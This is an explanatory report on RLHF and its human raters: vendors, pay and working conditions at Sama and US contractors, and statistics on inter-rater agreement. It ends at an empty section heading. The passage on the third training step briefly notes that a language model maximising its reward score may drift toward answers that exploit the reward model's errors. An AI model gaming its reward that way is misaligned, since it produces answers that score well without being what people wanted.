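# The human labor behind RLHF: who rates AI answers, how far raters agree, and what they can judge

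## What raters do in RLHF, and which companies supply them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A model trained only to predict the next word of internet text can write fluently, but it often fails to follow instructions, makes up facts or produces abuse. RLHF partly corrects this. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that people would probably prefer. The method is now a standard stage in building chatbots.

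A rater is anyone paid to compare, score, label or write text for training an AI model. The industry also calls these people annotators, labelers or taskers. Most work through data vendors, companies that recruit and manage raters and sell their work to AI developers. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimates that each leading AI lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on these services. It is hard to choose a vendor well without knowing what its raters do.

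### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Much of today's practice comes from InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how GPT-3 first learned to imitate answers that raters had written to about 13,000 prompts. The feedback stage came next and had three steps.

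In one RLHF task, a rater reads a prompt and several of the model's answers, then ranks the answers from best to worst. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. Every pair of answers in a ranking gives a preference comparison, a choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. Ranking saves money because the rater reads the prompt only once to produce K(K−1)/2 comparisons from K answers, or six from four answers and 36 from nine.

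The second step builds the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number for how much raters would like that answer. No rater ever supplies that number. It has to come out of the choices, and the bridge is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and P(A ≻ B | x) is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The rewards r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores the reward model gives the two answers. The logistic function σ turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it is two points higher, its chance is 88%.

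Training then adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(reward of the winner − reward of the loser). If the model scored the rater's favorite two points higher, the penalty is 0.13. If it scored the favorite two points lower, the penalty is 2.13, and training makes a much larger correction. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only the differences between rewards carry information, since adding ten points to every answer's reward leaves every probability unchanged. A reward of 7 therefore has no meaning on its own, and an auditor who receives a table of raw reward scores learns very little about how good the answers are.

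In the third step the raters go home. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The trouble is that the reward model only approximates the raters, so a language model that chases its score without limit may drift toward answers that exploit its mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained on the reward minus a penalty:

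r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here y is the answer, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives it, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the model gave it before this step began, and β is the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become much more likely than it was before needs a higher reward to offset the penalty. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, a technique called direct preference optimization. This simplifies the computing, but someone still has to make the comparisons.

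Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### The people behind InstructGPT

About 40 contractors produced the data for that result. OpenAI found them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data vendor. The researchers screened candidates in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared both with their own flags and rankings. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flags and on rankings, and a 6 for the written replies. Ouyang and colleagues say the final choice of contractors was subjective.

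The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A second group, which came from the same vendors but took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening does not seem to have raised agreement, even though two of the four tests reward candidates for thinking like the researchers. How good 73% is depends on how often raters would agree by guessing. The reward models predicted raters' choices about as well as other raters did. They were right 72.4% of the time for the raters they had trained on and 69.6% of the time for raters they had never seen.

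The written instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of people. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluation. That change could alter which answer won, so a buyer has good reason to keep every version of the instructions with the data. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and themselves, rather than to human values in general.

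### What a developer buys

Training InstructGPT involved three kinds of human work that vendors still sell: written answers, preference comparisons and safety labels. Written answers give the model text to imitate, but they are slow and expensive to produce, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct text. Preference comparisons avoid these problems, since most people can pick the better of two answers faster than they can write a good one. For safety labels, the rater looks at one text and marks whether it contains sexual or violent content, gives harmful advice or denigrates a protected group. Even simple labels need careful design. OpenAI's researchers at first had raters judge whether an answer was "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone might use the text. Sama's staff in Kenya later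 labeled much harsher material for OpenAI.

The fourth product is the rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or another model uses to score an answer. A rubric for a medical question might require the answer to name a certain drug interaction and advise against a certain dose. Writing a rubric takes someone with professional knowledge of the subject, and demand has been shifting toward such people for several years.

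There are a few reasons for the move. The 2025 feature *Feeding the machine* calls preferences "a crude signal". A comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not why, so a reward model cannot easily separate a preference for the reasoning from a preference for the layout. Asking a generalist which of two competent legal memos is better does not help much either. Developers also increasingly want agents, models that carry out long jobs with software tools, and this requires raters to judge a finished piece of work rather than a paragraph of chat.

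For agents, vendors build simulated tasks called reinforcement learning environments. Each has a working copy of some software, a job to do in it, and a program that grades the result. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a clone of the Bloomberg financial terminal in which the model must find the five-year compound annual growth rate of a list of companies, and the grader checks its figures against the correct values. A clone of Excel may hold hundreds of tasks, such as building a table of revenue by region from raw data. An expert designs each task and decides what counts as success, and the grader can then run as often as the developer likes without a rater.

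Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work with 50 environments and 1,789 files, shows why expert raters need to know the field they judge. In one case, a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly found that either date would preserve a tax exclusion worth up to $250,000, but it didn't mention that the exclusion would lapse around the end of August 2027. A tax professional would include that deadline in the rubric, but a generalist comparing two such answers would quite likely miss the omission because everything they state is correct.

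This kind of work is expensive. A faithful clone of a Slack-style workplace costs about $300,000, according to Lawfare, which cites Epoch AI. In China, developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of a user's actions in an app and around 10,000 yuan for a full recording of a work process, according to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Buyers have become suspicious, according to the same article. They train a model with and without a purchased dataset to see whether it helps, and they blacklist vendors whose data is poor. Some vendors are also rumored to sell machine-made data under an expert's name. An error in a grader does more harm than an error in a single comparison, because the grader repeats it every time it runs. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, after a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

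### Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor compared

The three best-known American vendors, Surge, Scale and Mercor, are private companies, and their reported revenue figures come from leaked documents or unnamed sources. Mercor's figures are gross, meaning they include the large part of customers' payments that it passes on to its raters (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so a software company with the same revenue would keep far more of it. TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* reports that Surge and Scale count revenue in the same way, so the three vendors' figures are at least comparable with each other.

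Mercor's numbers are the most detailed. In July 2026 The Information reported, citing a financial document, that the company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) repeats the main figures: 91% of the revenue came from developers of AI models, and about two thirds went to contractors. Model developers therefore paid roughly $559 million and other customers $55 million. Contractors received about $409 million, so buyers paid around $1.50 for each dollar that reached a contractor. The other $205 million stayed with Mercor to cover its own staff, its software and any profit.

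That ratio may not last. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If contractors' pay remains the main cost, a 56% margin means the buyer pays about $2.27 for each dollar of expert pay. Mercor could also reach that margin by selling more software and less labor. A customer signing a long contract has reason to find out whether it is paying for labor or software.

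Surge AI grew without investors. According to Contrary Research, Edwin Chen left Twitter in 2020 and started the company with "a couple million" of personal savings, and Surge now has more than a million labelers. *Feeding the machine* describes it as profitable from the start, with reported revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for Scale. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge was considering its first outside funding, $1 billion at a valuation of $15 billion, and Forbes estimated that Chen still owned about 75% of the company. Surge paid its raters around $30 an hour, more than Scale paid. Both companies face lawsuits in California over the status of their contractors.

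Claims about workforce size are a poor guide for choosing among the three companies. Scale has advertised more than 700,000 degree holders, while Mercor cites about 30,000 professionals working in a given week. The larger numbers presumably include everyone who ever signed up. A buyer who needs tax accountants would do better to ask how many worked last month and what they worked on.

Other sellers are also growing quickly. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, had reached nearly $1 billion in annualized gross revenue from AI training, two people familiar with its finances told The Information. That was up from $550 million in January.

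### Ownership, leaks and rival customers

Scale AI was the obvious choice of supplier for years, until Meta bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion in June 2025 and hired away its founder, Alexandr Wang, and several other key people. Some customers reportedly stopped working with Scale that same month, and Reuters reported that Google, its largest customer, planned to leave. Antoine Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* sums up the episode with the remark that "neutrality is now part of the product". The concern is reasonable even though Meta did not buy a majority, because developers order data for the tasks their models do badly. Those orders reveal a developer's weaknesses and plans, which few developers want a competitor to see.

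Scale has since looked for business elsewhere. In July 2026 it named Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interprets the appointment as a turn toward ordinary companies as customers. In early December Scale cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves the leading labs, though a spokesperson said the company was "continuing to invest" in the business. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, still lists OpenAI and Google among that team's customers, so the break of 2025 may have been less complete than it looked, or some of the work may have come back. A lab considering Scale now has to ask what Meta can see and whether the people who know the project will stay until it ends.

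Mercor has no such owner, but it has had a serious leak. In March 2026 attackers got into the company through software from an outside supplier, which is known as a supply-chain attack. 硅星人 puts the loss at four terabytes of data and mentions a class action. Wired reported that Meta, which was buying from Mercor despite its stake in Scale, suspended the work. Meta had not resumed it by July. Even so, Foody (2026) announced in November, in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of a year before. Employees can also take information with them when they leave. Scale has sued Mercor, alleging that a former Scale employee who joined Mercor took more than 100 confidential documents, some of them about customer strategies.

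Mercor works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the same time. A lab that doesn't want to share a vendor with its competitors has few alternatives, because four American companies hold more than 75% of the market for simulated tasks, according to an industry count cited by Lawfare. Years of repeat orders have taught these vendors how to find and fill a model's gaps, which makes them hard to replace. They also carry that knowledge from one customer to another. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, writes of its work for labs and for ordinary companies, "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." He is promoting Mercor, but a lab might worry that what Mercor learns from it will benefit other customers.

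Some of those other customers are Chinese. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI labs together spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. If Hovde's figure still holds, that is around half of what a single leading lab spends. EconoTimes notes in *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) that the estimate covers data work in general, with no separate number for simulated tasks. The purchases are legal, according to Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door*. King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, names Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as the reported sellers. None answered the reporter's questions.

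Surge's independence from the labs is therefore no protection here, and Mercor seems to want more of this business. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people with knowledge of the company's plans, who said it would open an office in Asia in 2027 and was seeking Chinese developers as clients. The founders of Scale and micro1, vendors that compete with Mercor, have publicly attacked it over its Chinese sales, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy American models.

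Vendors that work for Chinese companies also face a political risk. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, argues that vendors who want American government contracts should stop working for Chinese companies that the Pentagon has linked to China's military. If this became law, a vendor might have to drop one group of customers at short notice. A contract can reserve a dataset for one buyer and forbid its resale, but it is much harder to write a clause that stops an expert or the vendor's project manager from using what they learned on one customer's job to do the next customer's job better.

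## Hiring, paying and protecting the raters

The vendor, rather than the developer, usually sets the raters' wages, the pace of their work and the help they get with disturbing material. The best-documented example is the work Sama's staff in Nairobi did for OpenAI between November 2021 and March 2022.

### Sama's work for OpenAI

Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, marketed itself as an "ethical AI" supplier. Perrigo's (2023) TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four Sama workers. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, together worth about $200,000, for labeling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen workers worked in three teams, one for each subject. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50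 an hour, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour.

These were safety labels, not preference comparisons, and OpenAI used them to train a detector, a separate model that recognizes toxic text. OpenAI built the detector into ChatGPT and also used the work to help remove toxic text from its training data. People often cite the case as an example of how RLHF harms workers. That is a little inaccurate, but the case is still relevant to anyone buying comparisons, since a rater who compares two answers to an abusive prompt may have to read much the same material.

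Most of the workers were agents, the most junior grade. An agent's basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, about $170, with a bonus of around $70 for handling explicit content and a commission for accuracy and speed. After tax this came to at least $1.32 an hour, or $1.44 for an agent who beat every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, could earn up to $2 an hour. Kenya has no single minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time was $1.52 an hour.

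Sama and OpenAI disputed much of the workers' account, as Perrigo records.

| Point in dispute | The workers' account, or the documents | The companies' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250, according to three workers | Sama: 70. OpenAI: it set no productivity targets |
| Take-home pay per hour | About $1.32 to $2 | Sama: $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counseling | All four workers called it rare and unhelpful. Two could attend only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused one-to-one sessions | Sama: individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |
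| The $12.50 rate | Six to nine times the workers' take-home pay | Sama: it covered all costs, including premises, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders |
| The early end | Managers told workers that a TIME article about Sama's Facebook moderators was the reason | Sama: OpenAI had added illegal categories to a pilot project for collecting images. OpenAI: a miscommunication |

The number of passages in a shift affects both the price of each passage and the strain on the worker. OpenAI paid $112.50 for a nine-hour shift, which works out to between $0.45 and $0.75 a passage by the workers' count and $1.61 by Sama's. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker had about two minutes for each passage at the workers' highest count of 250 a shift, and nearly eight minutes at Sama's count of 70.

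OpenAI's spending allows a rough check of the two figures. OpenAI put the final value of the work at about $150,000, which would buy 12,000 hours, or some 1,333 shifts. At Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift, workers would have labeled about 93,000 passages. At the workers' figure of 150, they would have labeled about 200,000. OpenAI sent Sama "tens of thousands" of passages, which fits Sama's figure better, but the workers' figure could also fit if several people labeled each passage. OpenAI could have settled the question by dividing the number of labels it received by the hours it paid for.

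The dispute over pay is smaller than it looks. Sama's lowest figure is only two cents above the most an agent could earn according to Perrigo, and it is still below the receptionist's minimum. Sama declined to say which jobs paid anything close to $3.74. Its explanation for the $12.50 is plausible, because offices and supervisors cost money. But OpenAI paid at least six dollars for each dollar a worker took home, while Mercor's customers pay around $1.50 for each dollar that reaches a contractor. The comparison is imperfect, since Mercor's contractors pay their own taxes and mostly don't need an office.

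Both accounts of the counseling could also be true. Workers may have had the right to see a therapist at any time but no time to do so, and the four Perrigo interviewed blamed the pressure to be productive. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could get one-to-one counseling and refuse any task without penalty, and that their exposure to explicit content would be limited. These are sensible protections, but OpenAI left pay and mental health to Sama, and its understanding could not protect workers unless someone checked with them that it was correct.

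The pay also seems to have weakened the right to refuse. The content bonus made up nearly 30% of an agent's salary and bonus combined, and agents who left the explicit work would lose it. When the project ended, Sama moved most of the workers to other work without the bonus, and some lost their jobs. One recalled telling management that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families."

It is unclear whether Sama ended its OpenAI work because of the image project, TIME's article on the Facebook moderators, or both. The image pilot began in February 2022. TIME published the article on February 14, and three days later Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Sama delivered its last labels in March, eight months early, and said it had dismissed the people who accepted the image request without proper review.

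### The end of Sama

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would end all work on text and content moderation, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook, and cut about 200 jobs in Nairobi. It continued to label images and video, much of it for Meta, Facebook's parent company. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, argues that Sama's backers in international development overlooked the risk of this dependence on a single customer.

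The Meta work later included footage from the company's Ray-Ban smart glasses. Early in 2026, two Swedish newspapers working with Kenyan journalists found that workers in Nairobi were routinely reviewing what users had filmed. According to the AI Incident Database, this included private moments of people who did not know they were being recorded. Lawsuits and regulatory inquiries followed, and Meta paused the work and then ended the contract. AI Directory reports that Meta said it did so because Sama did not meet its standards.

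Sama sent redundancy notices to 1,108 Nairobi workers on April 16, 2026. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) adds that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. The layoffs were due to take effect before the end of the month, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, so the workers had about two weeks' notice. Sama promised them counseling and help with the transition.

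Seven months later, Sama told creditors in a letter that it was winding down and selling its assets, according to Perrigo (2026), *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. Several groups of former workers have made claims against the company. In one Kenyan case, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, roughly $28 million, from Meta and Sama over trauma and exploitation, according to Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. Liquidation hurts such claimants because people who win damages from a failed company usually have to wait with its other creditors and may get only part of the money.

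Journalists twice exposed conditions at Sama, and both times workers lost income soon afterward. The coverage may not have caused either loss, but a rater who saw this happen would have good reason to keep quiet. Some workers have organized anyway. Workers at Sama voted to unionize after TIME's article on Facebook moderation, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes a newer Kenyan group, the Data Labelers Association, that campaigns against low pay in AI training.

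### A randomized trial of Sama's jobs

Sama also has good evidence in its favor from a randomized trial, which few other vendors can offer. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, followed 1,115 young applicants to Sama's free training course, meant for people with low incomes and little formal work experience. The three researchers, all at MIT, randomly assigned applicants to three groups. A control group of 281 got neither training nor a referral, 286 got ten days of training in digital work, and 548 got the training plus a referral for a job at Sama's Nairobi center. The last survey took place about two and a half years later.

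By then the applicants with a referral earned 37% more a month than the control group (60% more for women and 26% more for men), and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. They also rated their lives half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. These averages include everyone who got a referral, but only about half of them ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was probably about twice as large. Training without a referral had little effect. After 16 months the trainees who got only training were doing slightly worse than the control group, perhaps because they were holding out for technical jobs that did not come. By the end their earnings were not significantly different from the control group's.

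Because assignment was random, it is hard to argue that Sama simply hired people who would have done well anyway. About 85% of the control and referral groups answered the last survey. Sama's own surveys of former workers were much weaker, and Vota cites a 2016 audit in which only 32% of those sampled had responded.

The trial does not settle the argument over the OpenAI project, though. It ran from 2016 to 2020, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, and the jobs involved tasks such as tagging images for Google and Walmart. The surveys did not test how months of reading about abuse affect a person, which could harm them even if the job raised their income.

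The trial's wage figure is also closer to Perrigo's than it first appears. Atkin and colleagues call the pay generous, at an average of $301 a month with benefits, or about 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. Over 22 nine-hour shifts, that comes to $1.52 an hour, the same as the minimum Perrigo gives for a Nairobi receptionist. Critics and defenders of Sama could therefore describe the same wage differently and both be right, depending on which minimum they used.

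Former Sama workers in the trial still earned more than the control group, which suggests that the experience was useful elsewhere. But this comparison was not random, because people choose when to leave a job. As Vota points out, these workers also left one at a time while Sama was hiring, and nobody has measured what happens when 1,108 people with the same skills start looking for work in the same month.

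### Contractors in the United States

American raters earn far more than Sama's workers did, but many have little security. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America's branch for Alphabet workers and the advocacy group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 data workers with 15 long interviews. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, so the rest may struggle to pay for a therapist if the work distresses them.

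Unpaid waiting lowers the effective hourly wage. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week effectively earns $11.76 an hour. Most workers (87%) also said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for, and more than half of those with a time limit per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

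A union that campaigns for these workers ran the survey, and the 160 respondents cannot represent the whole industry. Surge has paid about twice the survey's median, and experts at Mercor can earn much more than that. The figures show what can go wrong in this work, but they should not be treated as a national average.

Many American raters are classified as independent contractors, which generally means they get no minimum wage, overtime or unemployment insurance. Whether this classification is legal depends on the state. In California, a worker normally counts as an employee unless the company can prove that it does not control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent business doing the same kind of work. The second condition is hard for a data vendor to meet, because its usual business is rating. California applies a looser test to lawyers,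 accountants and some other licensed professionals, but it is unclear whether grading a chatbot's legal memo counts as practicing law.

Scale AI has faced the most litigation. Steve McKinney, a former worker, filed a class action in San Francisco in late 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), the complaint alleges that Scale's Outlier division recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to cut or refuse their pay when a project ran over its time limit. Scale has agreed to settle the case for $12.5 million, the law firm King & Siegel reports in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*. A judge must approve a class settlement but doesn't have to decide whether the raters were employees, so that question remains open for other vendors.

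In May 2025 another former worker, Chloe Agape, sued Scale and its staffing contractor HireArt over unpaid wages. Gazetteer SF reported that the federal Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale the same day.

The law firm that brought the McKinney case also sued Surge AI in 2025. Dzieza, in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*, reports complaints that Surge tightly controls how and when its contractors work and does not pay them for the long training and testing required before a project. Dzieza had found both problems throughout the industry two years earlier. The Surge case has had no widely reported outcome.

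Another case is in federal court in Texas. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that a hiring startup supplying workers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asked the judge in June to send a proposed class action to arbitration. The description fits Mercor. In arbitration, a private decision-maker hears the dispute, usually one worker at a time. Few people will go through that over a few hundred dollars, so a company that wins such a motion may never have to defend its contracts in open court.

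European law may do more for some raters. The EU's platform work directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, applies to companies that organize paid work through an app or website, including online work, and use automated systems to manage it. A rater in Spain who gets tasks through an American vendor's platform should be covered, and if the facts point to control by the platform, the vendor has to prove that the rater is not an employee. The directive applies only to work done inside the EU, so it does not cover a rater in Nairobi or Texas. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labor standards, has been preparing a convention with a wider reach. In 2025 its members agreed to aim for a binding text and put the final negotiation on the agenda for June 2026. The draft covers online work. But ILO conventions normally take effect a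 year after two countries ratify them and bind only the countries that ratify, so raters cannot yet rely on this one.

### What a buyer should check

For now the buyer's contract may protect raters more than the law does. The first thing to check is how much raters earn per hour when unpaid time is counted, which a vendor's advertised rate is not enough to show. The buyer can ask the vendor for a month of payments to a random sample of raters, ask those raters how many hours they spent on tasks, training, tests and waiting, and divide the payments by the hours. The hours should come from the raters because a vendor that doesn't pay for waiting has little reason to record it.

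Contracts should set numerical limits on raters' exposure to disturbing text, such as a maximum number of passages or minutes per day for each category of content. OpenAI already sorted its material into coded categories, so it could have set a limit for each. The buyer can then check the limits against the labels delivered and the hours billed, without relying on anyone's memory of a shift.

A right to refuse tasks is worth little if refusing costs a rater a third of their pay. Raters who decline a category should move to other work at the same rate for the rest of the project, and the vendor should report how often this happens. If nobody has refused a task in months of grim material, the buyer should probably worry. The vendor should also report how many individual counseling sessions took place in paid time, not just how many were available. Counseling should continue after the project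 ends, because raters may still be distressed.

The last item is notice, which costs less than buyers may expect. A month's pay for all 1,108 workers Sama let go in April, at the trial's average of $301, would have cost about $334,000. A contract can require the buyer to put that sum in a separate account from the start, where the vendor's other creditors cannot reach it, and to pay it out if the buyer leaves early.

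## Measuring disagreement between raters and deciding what to do with it

Two raters who read the same pair of answers often choose differently. A buyer can measure how often by giving several raters the same items, usually a small share of the project, and comparing their choices. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters make the same choice, overstates how reliable the ratings are, because people who guess also agree some of the time.

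### Agreement beyond chance

The usual correction for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 73% of comparisons, about the rate among InstructGPT's raters. They would agree on 50% by guessing, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. Their agreement is a little under halfway between chance and perfect.

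Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the other. If two raters each mark 90% of texts as safe at random, they will agree about 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44, slightly lower than the kappa for the 73% agreement above. A figure of 90% agreement on safety labels is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how rare the unsafe texts were. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of raters, and it can penalize large gaps between scores more than small ones. Both measures are negative when raters agree less often than expected by chance.

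For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V(answers) / ( V(answers) + V(raters) + V(rest) )

V stands for variance. V(raters) comes from some raters being harsher than others, and V(rest) covers everything else, including a rater's own inconsistency. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. The ICC can be low because the raters disagree widely or because the answers differ little. A high ICC doesn't prove that the raters are right, since they may all miss the same error.

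### Four causes of disagreement

The remedy for low agreement depends on its cause, which an agreement score alone does not show. Careless raters contradict themselves and get easy items wrong. When the instructions are unclear, each rater is consistent, but raters disagree over particular words or borderline cases, and a better rule resolves the disagreement. Raters with different values are also consistent, but they still disagree once everyone understands the rule. Raters with no settled preference work carefully and get easy items right, but choose differently when they see a contested item again.

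Two cheap checks help separate these. The buyer can slip in items with known answers, such as a comparison where one answer gets a sum wrong. These items must have a right answer, or the buyer will penalize raters for their opinions. The buyer can also repeat some comparisons a few days later with the two answers in the opposite order. This catches raters who always click on the left and shows which questions people have stable views about.

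Labels written by a chatbot can pass both checks, because a chatbot gets the easy items right and repeats itself fairly reliably. Several raters who use the same chatbot will also agree with each other more than honest raters do, so unusually high agreement on contested items can be a warning sign. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, used a chatbot to summarize medical abstracts. Veselovsky and other colleagues later put the share at around 30% in a similar task, and roughly halved it by asking workers not to use chatbots and taking steps such as disabling copy and paste.

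Those figures are old and cover writing tasks done by open crowdworkers rather than screened experts. Choosing between two answers takes one click, so it leaves much less evidence of chatbot use than a pasted paragraph. A buyer could check how closely each rater's choices on contested items match those of popular chatbots, and ask anyone with a very close match to explain a few choices on a call.

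### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Hiring experts does not necessarily eliminate disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) collected 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health problems. Three certified psychiatrists practiced with a rubric for 90 minutes, then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written it.

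| Factor | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Every ICC is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the overall ICC from 0.269 to 0.525, which still rates only as "fair". By the same formula, a buyer would need nine psychiatrists per reply to reach 0.75 overall, and 32 to reach it on the boundaries factor.

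Jafari and colleagues emphasize that raters disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On a five-point scale, the average spread was 0.598 points for replies that might support suicidal thinking and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for replies about ADHD. It was slightly higher, at 0.602, for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but it is only about a seventh of a point.

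In interviews afterward, the psychiatrists described different clinical approaches. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it could not. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and never seek help. The third stressed cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Few replies did, so this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. The first psychiatrist was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

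A clearer rubric could have settled that last dispute by stating whether a reply needs an explicit reminder. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help, because one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical view. They are probably right that the experts would still disagree in private. But the developer has to decide whether its product gives the reminder, and it is better to write that decision down than to settle the question by averaging scores of 2 and 4.

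The study had only three raters, all psychiatrists trained in the United States, who judged single replies without any later conversation. Each rater scored each reply once, so the study could not measure how often they would contradict themselves. The replies may also have been fairly similar in quality, which would lower the ICC even if the psychiatrists gave similar scores. The harm scores are hard to interpret because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm.

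### How the choice of raters changes the model

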